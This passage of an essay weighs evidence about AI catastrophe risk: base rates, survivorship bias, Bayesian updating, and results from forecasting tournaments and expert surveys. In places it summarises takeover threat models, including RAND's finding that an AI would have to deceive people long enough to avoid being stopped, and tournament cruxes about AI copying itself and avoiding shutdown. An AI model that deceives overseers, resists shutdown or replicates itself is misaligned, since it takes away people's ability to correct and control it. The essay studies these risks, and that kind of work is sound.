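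Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes a lot to an earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It described each year up to 2026. He foresaw sweeping restrictions on exports of AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and AI systems that worked through problems in steps. Other predictions were less accurate. He predicted that AI would match human experts at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the Internet into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened on nearly the scale he described.

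That is a good record for a story written in 2021 and some evidence that Kokotajlo understands the field. But people remember this scenario partly because it did well, and nobody kept a list of equally detailed ones that did badly. Counting hits afterward also inflates the score, since a vague prediction is easy to count as correct. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by fixing the questions in advance.

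We should expect mixed results like this from even an excellent scenario. Suppose a story contains 50 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. About 40 should come true, which would make the story very informative, but the chance that all 50 do is about 1 in 70,000.

### What RAND couldn't rule out

In a 2025 report on the risk of extinction from AI, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, examined three possible causes of extinction rather than telling one story from beginning to end. They asked what AI would have to do for nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate to kill everyone.

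The researchers found that killing everyone would be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. They concluded that an AI would have to intend to cause extinction, gain control over important physical systems, deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

Hamiel quotes the opening of their conclusion, where they say they couldn't show that AI could "definitely" create an extinction threat but "could not rule out the possibility". He complains that such wording makes tiny probabilities sound larger. He is right that the second half gives very little information, since a person could fail to rule out an event with a one-in-a-billion chance. But the first half gives equally little, because a 10% risk isn't definite either. Researchers could honestly write that sentence whether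 Hubinger's 10% or a skeptic's 0.1% was right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it gives neither side much support.

The analysis behind the sentence is more useful, because it shows how many survivors a story about a virus has to account for. It is less relevant to a takeover that people survive. It also covers only three causes, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers will underestimate the chance of a fourth. Still, the possibility of other routes doesn't justify any particular probability. Someone whose estimate rests mostly on routes that nobody has described should be able to say why they expect those routes to be easier than the ones RAND studied.

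### Too vague or too specific

Some critics of AI warnings, Hamiel among them, want to know exactly how AI would kill everyone. Others, when given a specific account, reply that anything so specific is very unlikely to happen. A critic who switches between these two responses can reject any warning, whether or not it is sound, so we learn nothing about the risk from the rejection.

It is fair to ask for a scenario when people disagree about whether something is possible. If a skeptic says software could never harm people without robots, describing one workable route is enough to refute the claim, even if that route is improbable. If a careful search finds no workable route, the estimated probability of harm should fall.

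Asking for a mechanism is also fair when there is no track record. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. An engineer who knew that could give a new dam a 0.3% chance of failing at that stage without saying where it would crack. Nobody has a figure like that for superintelligence, so a person who gives a high probability of catastrophe has to explain how an AI could gain power and why people would fail to stop it, though not details such as the month or the virus involved.

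It is fair to discount a story for being specific when someone's estimate depends on its details. A reader who expects superintelligence in 2027 because *AI 2027* describes it convincingly should think it less likely. Someone who is calm because they have read a detailed account of how AI companies will catch every problem in testing should likewise be less confident that the companies will do so.

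But the improbability of one story is a poor argument against the broader danger it illustrates. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, after engineers had felt certain they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction. If a worried engineer had written an account of the collapse the year before, giving the hour and the position of the first leak, the account would almost certainly have been wrong, but the dam would still have collapsed.

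## Which base rate applies to a risk without precedent?

No single base rate applies to AI catastrophe, because people can compare it with several kinds of past cases, and the rate depends heavily on which kind they choose. Comparing warnings about AI with prophecies of the end of the world gives a starting probability near zero, while comparing them with public warnings about health hazards may give one above 50%. A low starting probability is reasonable for a claim as extreme as human extinction, but evidence about AI can still raise the estimate a great deal.

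Skeptics often accuse people who fear AI of *base-rate neglect*, judging a case by its details while ignoring how similar cases usually turn out. They argue that predictions of doom have always failed, so this one will too. The argument depends on the *reference class*, the set of comparable cases that supplies the base rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which tries to quantify the risk, finds no historical precedents "or even close analogies" to draw on.

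### A series of panics

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, calls fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says all the earlier ones proved wrong.

Some of his examples are fair. The *New Republic* wrote in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and in the early 1970s other writers said the earth could not sustain 4 billion people. The earth now has about 8 billion. Terrible famines did follow in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but a worldwide famine never came, partly because farmers adopted crops with much higher yields.

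His pandemic example is weaker. In 2019 a pundit warned that another pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis counts this as a mistake because, he says, COVID-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million deaths from the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis suggests.

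Lewis's list of catastrophes that never occurred also includes the energy crisis, although oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and the zombie apocalypse, which nobody seriously forecast.

Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts posed a real existential risk that governments later reduced by dismantling weapons. No such war took place, so anyone who judged warnings only by what happened next would have to call this one a panic too. Lewis judges it by what thousands of warheads could have done. Warnings about AI should also be judged by the evidence behind them.

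Even if all of Lewis's examples were sound, they couldn't show how often warnings fail, because he wasn't counting the ones that came true.

### Counting the false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how many supposed false alarms really were false. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report on how governments respond to hazards. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting to a health or environmental risk.

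A case counted as a false alarm if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 |
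| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The four false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, a corn disease and swine flu.

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. They had a new strain resembling the flu that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials stopped the program over a possible link to a rare neurological disease.

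Hansen and Tickner doubt that Ford overreacted, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. So concern can be warranted even if the alarm turns out to be false. The response is easier to criticize than the concern. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee barely discussed the idea.

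Critics attacked the way the review sorted its cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that it called risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Cox was responding to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

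The Scientific Alliance, writing for Cambridge Network, complained that the review counted a scare as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. This rule excludes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents. The Alliance wrongly says that the review classed this case as uncertain. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

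The share of cases that count as real depends heavily on these choices. Of the 32 cases that the review called either real or false, it called 28 real, or 88%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false lowers the share to 65%. Counting every case as false unless the review called it real lowers it to 32%, and Cox would dispute some of the 28.

None of these percentages is a base rate for warnings in general, because the review started with cases that somebody had already called false alarms. Most came from a few skeptical books, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. If the review's verdicts are even roughly right, skeptics often mistake real dangers for false alarms.

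The European Environment Agency goes further and concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. Its evidence can't show which mistake is more common, because both the false alarms and the ignored dangers were hand-picked. The editors and their advisers chose the ignored dangers, such as leaded gasoline, as case studies.

A better sample comes from Allan Mazur, who examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 over the health risks of technology. He used a list another researcher had compiled in the 1970s because scientists had since learned more about those cases. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article in Resources about his book, 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid.

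Mazur also found that warnings from normal research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. Hype did not distinguish true warnings from false ones, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.

These tendencies have exceptions. Rachel Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen when she warned about the pesticide DDT, and her readers had just lived through other scares, but DDT did harm wildlife.

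Mazur's 58% would be a very high starting estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. His cases were health hazards, not threats to humanity's survival, and a warning could be valid without its worst version coming true. Researchers could also study people or animals exposed to many of these hazards, but they can't yet study the effects of a superintelligence, because none exists.

### The trouble with coffee

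Other skeptics compare AI with technologies that they say caused needless panic. algon33's *the doomers were right* lists their usual examples: people feared that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and that machines would put textile workers out of work. It also notes that LeCun has compared fear of AI with fear of coffee. The title suggests that the people who raised such fears were right, and power looms did put a great many hand weavers out of work.

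The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, wrote an essay in 2024 about what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He could not see why one mistaken fear should be much evidence about AI, so he tried to reconstruct the reasoning.

Perhaps the coffee example is meant to prove that such fears *can* be wrong. If so, it refutes only the few people who are completely certain of catastrophe. Alexander admitted that his own side argues this way too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That shows that a confident denial can be wrong, but it is very little evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

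Perhaps coffee is instead a reminder of other panics that came to nothing. People can also remember dangers that others took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, so anyone who wants to get a base rate from these memories would have to show which kind of mistake is more common.

Alexander also argued that the fear of coffee could count as one small piece of evidence among many if the skeptic had picked a past fear at random and found that it was false. But if the skeptic went looking for a false alarm, finding one is no surprise. Alexander added that coffee is a doubtful example anyway, because rulers feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and some did.

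Some of his readers made better cases for the argument than he had. One wrote that people have predicted disaster from almost every new technology and have nearly always been mostly wrong, so anyone who hasn't yet looked at the evidence about AI should start by thinking a catastrophe is very unlikely. The reader added that this was no reason to ignore the evidence. This version of the argument is the strongest and seems right, but nobody has shown how low the starting probability should be.

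Other readers thought these examples of unforeseen disasters supported the skeptic, because they also showed how bad people are at forecasting in general. But if forecasts are that unreliable, LeCun's "zero concerns" is as doubtful as Hubinger's 10%.

Another reader quoted an earlier essay in which Alexander described being persuaded by a clever argument, then by the rebuttal, and then by the rebuttal to that. The reader argued that someone in that position may do better to trust the track record of similar claims than their own ability to spot the flaw. That is sensible for someone with an evening to spend on AI, but a professional critic has less of an excuse for not examining the argument itself.

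Readers also pointed out that a warning can look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that could not handle the new date, and little went wrong. Some people now remember this "Y2K bug" as a panic. However, one reader had expected serious damage anyway, because roughly half of small businesses had done nothing, and was surprised by how little there was. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, but that reader's forecast was still too gloomy. (Readers disagreed in much the same way about the early COVID-19 warnings.)

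### Builders and rivals

In most technology panics, outsiders raised the alarm and the people who knew the technology were calm. One of Alexander's readers noted that AI seems to reverse this. Hinton and Christiano helped create the methods they now worry about. That makes a comparison with coffee less apt. Another reader suggested a comparison with the atomic scientists who warned about nuclear weapons.

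These cases are too few to give a base rate. The atomic scientists warned of a danger that even Lewis calls real, but the war they feared hasn't happened. Some of the recombinant DNA researchers who publicly worried about dangerous new organisms later regretted raising the alarm, but others did not. AI also differs from both cases because so many company leaders give high estimates of the risk while continuing to build the technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports estimates of about 10% to 25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

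Some of Alexander's readers made a more alarming comparison. Coffee, trains and television are tools, which do nothing unless people use them, but these readers argued that a superintelligence would be more like a rival species, and they pointed to what happened to the Neanderthals. Humans have driven many less intelligent animals to extinction, often without meaning to, because they wanted the same land.

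This class has no agreed count either. Close rivals of humans did badly, but rats, crows and thousands of other species have lived alongside people quite successfully. Neanderthals also had no influence over how *Homo sapiens* developed, while people can test AI systems, change them or decide not to build them.

The choice between these classes depends on what someone already believes about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a survey by Severin Field that found two camps among experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of catastrophe, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. A skeptic who cites past technology panics has already assumed that AI is a tool, just as someone who cites the Neanderthals has assumed that it is an agent.

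| Reference class | Record | Suggested starting point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end of the world | No successes | Near zero | Nobody would be left to record a success |
| Panics about new technology | Many failures, but no full count | Low | Skeptics choose the examples |
| Public warnings about health hazards | 18 of 31 valid | 58% | The harms were much smaller |
| Warnings by a technology's builders | A handful of cases | Unclear | Too few to count |
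| Species that met a more capable rival | Many extinctions, but no agreed count | High for close rivals | Nobody designed the rival |

The anxious patients whose predictions didn't come true 91.4% of the time don't belong in this table. They were worrying about their own lives over the next month, so their record can't be used as a base rate for AI catastrophe.

### What survivors can't find

Interviews with 100 people who have played Russian roulette cannot show that the game is safe, because the players it killed cannot be interviewed. Human history has the same gap, because people can find records of wars, plagues and famines, but no human could find a record of human extinction.

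Anyone who checks the record of extinction predictions will find that all of them have failed so far, because a correct one would have left nobody to check. Even if half of all such predictions came true across a thousand inhabited planets, historians on the surviving planets would report that every past prediction on their own planet had been wrong.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this reasoning to natural disasters. About 65 million years ago, an asteroid struck the earth and helped wipe out the dinosaurs. Humans might not have evolved if it had been too small to clear the way for them, or large enough to kill their ancestors too. Since people could only have appeared after an impact of about the right size, the disasters in the earth's past are not a fair sample.

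Suppose intelligent life could develop on 200 planets, half of which suffer a huge impact. It develops on all 100 planets that escape, but on only 10 of those that are hit. Of the 110 planets with scientists, only 10 have a crater to find, so scientists who pooled their records would put the chance of an impact at 9%, when it was 50%. If intelligent life never developed on the planets that were hit, they would put it at zero.

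This point, however, applies only to disasters that leave nobody to observe them. People could have survived the famines on Lewis's list, so the failure of those predictions still counts as evidence. The same goes for an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

Researchers can also look for evidence that does not depend on human survival. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers fears that a particle collider could destroy the earth or the universe. The earth's survival is weak evidence against such catastrophes, because observers always find that their own planet has survived. But if these catastrophes were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, and the earth formed rather late. Its late formation therefore gives an upper limit on their frequency that is not biased by our survival.

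*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* estimates the risk of extinction from an asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Hubinger's 10% in a decade, or about 1% per year, is at least a million times higher. But an asteroid estimate can't show that he is wrong, just as the number of people struck by lightning can't show whether a new drug is safe.

Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, but never with a superintelligence. That mismatch matters more than the extinctions missing from the record, because even with a complete record, human survival so far would be weak evidence about AI.

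Survivorship weakens one reassuring argument, but it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, so the probability has to depend on other evidence. One of Alexander's readers suggested counting near misses, because people live to report them. The reader recalled that shipping has about 100 near misses for every disaster on the scale of the *Titanic*. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, or which of the 2026 break-ins would count as near misses.

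A missing record may also make people worry too little. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that people tend to neglect rare catastrophes. Societies learn to manage common problems through experience, but they get no practice with a disaster that has never happened.

### From 1% to 17%

A base rate is only a starting point, as it was for the patients who feared heart attacks. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and then finds evidence that is 20 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. The new probability is:

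(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.20 / 1.19 = 17%

The danger is still probably not real, but a 17% chance of catastrophe would be an emergency. Staying at 1% would ignore the evidence, and jumping to 95% because the evidence is strong would neglect the base rate.

The 1% could come from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record. It divides the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. For 98 prophecies that all failed, it gives 1/100. But the formula assumes that the next case is like the others, and people dispute whether AI is.

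Other starting points give very different results. The last column shows what happens if the evidence is just as strong in the reassuring direction.

| Starting probability | Evidence 20 times likelier if the danger is real | Evidence 20 times likelier if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 58% | 97% | 6% |

Two people can update correctly on the same alarming evidence and end up at 2% and 69%, because one started from a base rate of 0.1% and the other from 10%. Someone who can't decide between those two reference classes shouldn't simply choose the more comfortable one. Giving them equal weight produces a starting probability of about 5%, which the same evidence would raise to about 52%.

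Someone making this calculation can easily count the same fact twice. If they choose a class with a higher base rate because the people warning about AI are scientists, they can't also include the scientists' warnings in the factor of 20. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Carlsmith had "outside view" doubts about his argument, meaning doubts that came from standing back from its details, and he tried to allow for them in his probabilities. A critic who lowers Carlsmith's 5% because arguments of that kind usually fail may be counting doubts that Carlsmith already included.

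The factor of 20 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Grey and Segerie note that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that each estimate depends on personal judgments, such as how hard alignment will be.

Strong enough evidence can overcome almost any base rate. A lottery ticket might have one chance in ten million of winning, but a woman who sees her numbers on the lottery's official website should believe she has won, because the website very rarely posts wrong numbers and is even less likely to post wrong numbers that match her ticket. Evidence about superintelligence is far less reliable, so two people who agree about all of it can still reach very different estimates of the risk if they started with different reference classes.

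## Have the worried or the unworried forecast AI better?

Neither side has a clearly better record. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the experts were more worried about AI than the other forecasters and underestimated its progress by less. But among individual participants, accuracy on the questions settled so far was almost unrelated to how worried they were.

If concern about AI were mostly catastrophizing, we would expect worried people to overestimate other risks too, such as nuclear war. This is only a rough test, because someone can be sensible about everything except one fear. In Hengen and Alpers's survey, for example, people afraid of spiders didn't think they were more likely to encounter one, only that the encounter would go worse.

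### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or *superforecasters*, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They gave probabilities for dozens of events, some due within two years and others as late as 2100, and tried to persuade each other. Because the forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked in time to pick winners, the organizers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

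According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

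Hardly anyone changed their mind, which some participants later blamed on the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and forgetting the subject in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when no result will ever show they were wrong. They point out that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

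This pattern counts somewhat against the worried, but it is weak evidence that they were catastrophizing. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 short-range questions, which counts against the idea that worried people exaggerate everything.

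Other results fit that idea better. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, as they would if they were gloomy about danger in general. But they could also have had a reason that applied to all three, such as doubting that governments handle emergencies well. Participants who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The organizers are testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable judgment, but it may only show that people with typical views can more easily guess what others will answer.

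The format of a question can change the probability people give. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people asked for the risk of extinction as odds gave answers about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this. Both of those groups answered in the same format, so the effect probably doesn't explain much of the gap between them, but it is a reason to be wary of treating either 3% or 0.38% as a precise belief.

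### Who saw the progress coming

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
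|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because general progress in language models would raise all four scores. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore probably much closer to the ratio for a single question than to the product of all four, which is about 65 and would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

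The table also compares experts with superforecasters, not worried people with unworried ones. When the institute ranked participants by their accuracy on all settled questions, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

That result isn't strong evidence that worry and accuracy are unrelated, because the questions were a poor test of skill. Many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by following either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Someone good at such questions may be no better than anyone else at judging what happens when a technology does something new.

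The experts were too hopeful about green technology, even more so than the superforecasters, so they weren't pessimistic about everything. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was about 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They seem to have expected technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

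### Forecasts made since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. If AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all nonphysical work arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year for its arrival was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts had since the previous summer.

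Yet about 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Expecting fast progress is different from expecting disaster, so predicting an Olympiad medal does not show that AI is dangerous.

The panel did think that faster progress would make disaster likelier. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

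| If AI progress to 2030 is | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts were much less alarmed about the next few years than Christiano, who gave about a 50% chance of a takeover within three years if AI development goes at full speed. A takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, though. The panelists also answered before the mathematical results and further break-ins of the summer and fall.

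Though calm about extinction, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, and the public 35%.

AI has progressed faster than some of the panel's forecasts. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, the median expert forecast a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

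A bigger surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One panelist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". On November 20, 2026, a mathematician announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two organizations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

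A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. Some panelists had also given low figures partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Still, the Olympiad medal, the test scores and the Riemann proof all surprised forecasters in the same direction, which suggests that they had underestimated AI in mathematics. This doesn't favor the worried, though, because experts, superforecasters and the public had given broadly similar answers to the prize question.

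Forecasts about AI in general haven't always been too low. A separate survey asked people at the start of 2025 to predict that year's developments. As a group, they were about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025.

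Some people who work on AI safety revised their forecasts when progress was slower than they had feared. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher lowered his odds that AI would soon fully automate AI research, because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress he had thought possible. Anxious patients often fail to register that a feared event didn't happen, so his revision is some evidence that he wasn't catastrophizing, even if later events make it look premature.

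### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to get worried and unworried people to agree, this time giving 22 participants eight weeks to discuss only AI. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people at Open Philanthropy and in the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

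The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports little convergence between people concerned about AI and skeptics. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

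Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason they disagreed. Their different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

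The groups differed much more about the long run. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450, though both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These estimates are close partly because they include outcomes milder than extinction. Even so, the skeptics mostly thought AI would change the world slowly, not that it was safe, and many found their own estimates worryingly high.

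The two groups also started from different reference classes. The skeptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that they might use long arguments because of their position rather than a taste for such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the record. Another replied that if an argument can't persuade a group of smart people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough.

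That reply has some force, since the skeptics put in more hours than the people trying to persuade them. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change usually works. The same habit could leave them unmoved by a good argument that something unprecedented was coming. The tournament also didn't show that people who were more accurate on short-range questions gave lower estimates of long-term risk, which would have made the superforecasters' records stronger evidence. Another reader noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a very strong record, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

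### Do experts worry because they know more?

Perhaps skeptical experts just haven't studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Experts who knew it better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23).

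That correlation is weak. Squaring it shows that familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in experts' answers. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but fear of AI could also lead people to study AI safety. About 10 of the 111 experts worked in AI safety, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Those few people could account for a good part of the correlation.

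Field also had participants read a short passage, and most of them got a warning about advanced technology. If skeptics mainly lacked information, the warnings should have made them more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not enough to rule out chance. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because people learn very little from a few minutes of reading.

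Survey results also depend on who responds. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed did, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part. The tournament had the same problem, since 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Some of the experts probably chose to study extinction because they were already worried about it. That doesn't make them wrong, and many cancer researchers presumably chose their subject because they feared cancer. But a high average among people who study a risk is weaker evidence than the same average among people who had no view when they began.

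Surveys of AI researchers in general partly avoid this problem. In one from 2024, over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Most of those researchers build AI systems for a living, so they have some reason to hope the danger is small, though few of them have spent long estimating it.

Field's respondents were less neatly divided than the public dispute suggests. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a person can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want someone to work on the problem.

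### What they disagree about

If worried people were mainly reacting to how terrible extinction would be, they should disagree with their opponents mostly over values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences in what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show about technology. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, including unstated ones. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from another speaker, more than 9,000 pairs, to find the premises behind each disagreement.

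Of these root disagreements, 40.1% were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts, and only 11.1% were about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that one failure could be final and that nobody can keep a self-modifying system free of errors forever.

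Across all the AI topics the guests discussed, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 versus 5.47). This resembles the longer chains of chronic worriers, but the difference is much too small to identify a worrier from a transcript. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on that podcast may have felt they had to argue harder.

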